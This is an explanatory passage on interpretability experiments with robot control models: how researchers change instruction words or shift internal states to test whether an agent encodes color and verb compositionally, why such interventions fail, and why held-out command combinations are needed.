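Changing the instruction midway tests that last point, though it alters the input and not the state directly. When the researchers changed only the named plate while the robot was approaching the red cube, the robot continued toward the cube. When they changed the named cube, it turned to the new one. When they changed the plate during placing, it switched to the new plate. Each word affected the movement only when it was relevant, which is the kind of selectivity a control for the other factor should find. This example is a single sequence, but a further comparison used one fixed image per example and 30 random seeds. The predicted paths separated by instructed color with CRAFT but largely overlapped after ordinary training.

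### When an intervention fails

An intervention may fail because the agent does not use the word, or because the direction is wrong, as with the probe in the tilted code. The agent may also hold several copies of the word. If a third unit repeats the color and the next layer can use either copy, removing the second number does not change the behavior. In a transformer, such copies can sit at other word positions. The intervention may also be at the wrong layer. Later layers can restore the original value after an early change, and a late change may come after the action module has already received the word.

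If a color shift does not change the behavior, the experimenter can replace the whole state at the chosen layer with the state from a run with the real command. If the behavior still does not change, the experimenter has probably chosen the wrong layer or too few word positions. If the full replacement works, the problem is more likely in the shift. It may have the wrong direction or size, or the agent may encode "blue" differently under "lift". Trying shifts taken from several verbs helps to separate these cases.

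### Why success also needs a held-out combination

Suppose the shift works and the agent lifts the blue block. If the agent trained on "lift blue", its later layers may have memorized what to do near that state. In that case, the additive layout helps the experimenter reach a familiar state, but the result does not show that the agent can act on a new combination of parts.

The stronger test uses an agent that never trained on "lift blue". The experimenter builds the state from the three trained commands, runs the agent from it, and separately gives the agent the real command. If the agent lifts the blue block both times, and the two states are close together, its code extends to the new combination and its later layers can use it. If only the constructed state works, the later layers can combine the parts, but the agent does not put them together when it processes the command. π0 came close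 to this case, since it could perform most of Li's new tasks with help but few on its own. If only the real command works, the agent generalizes in a way the shift does not capture, such as through a code in which the effect of "blue" depends on the verb.
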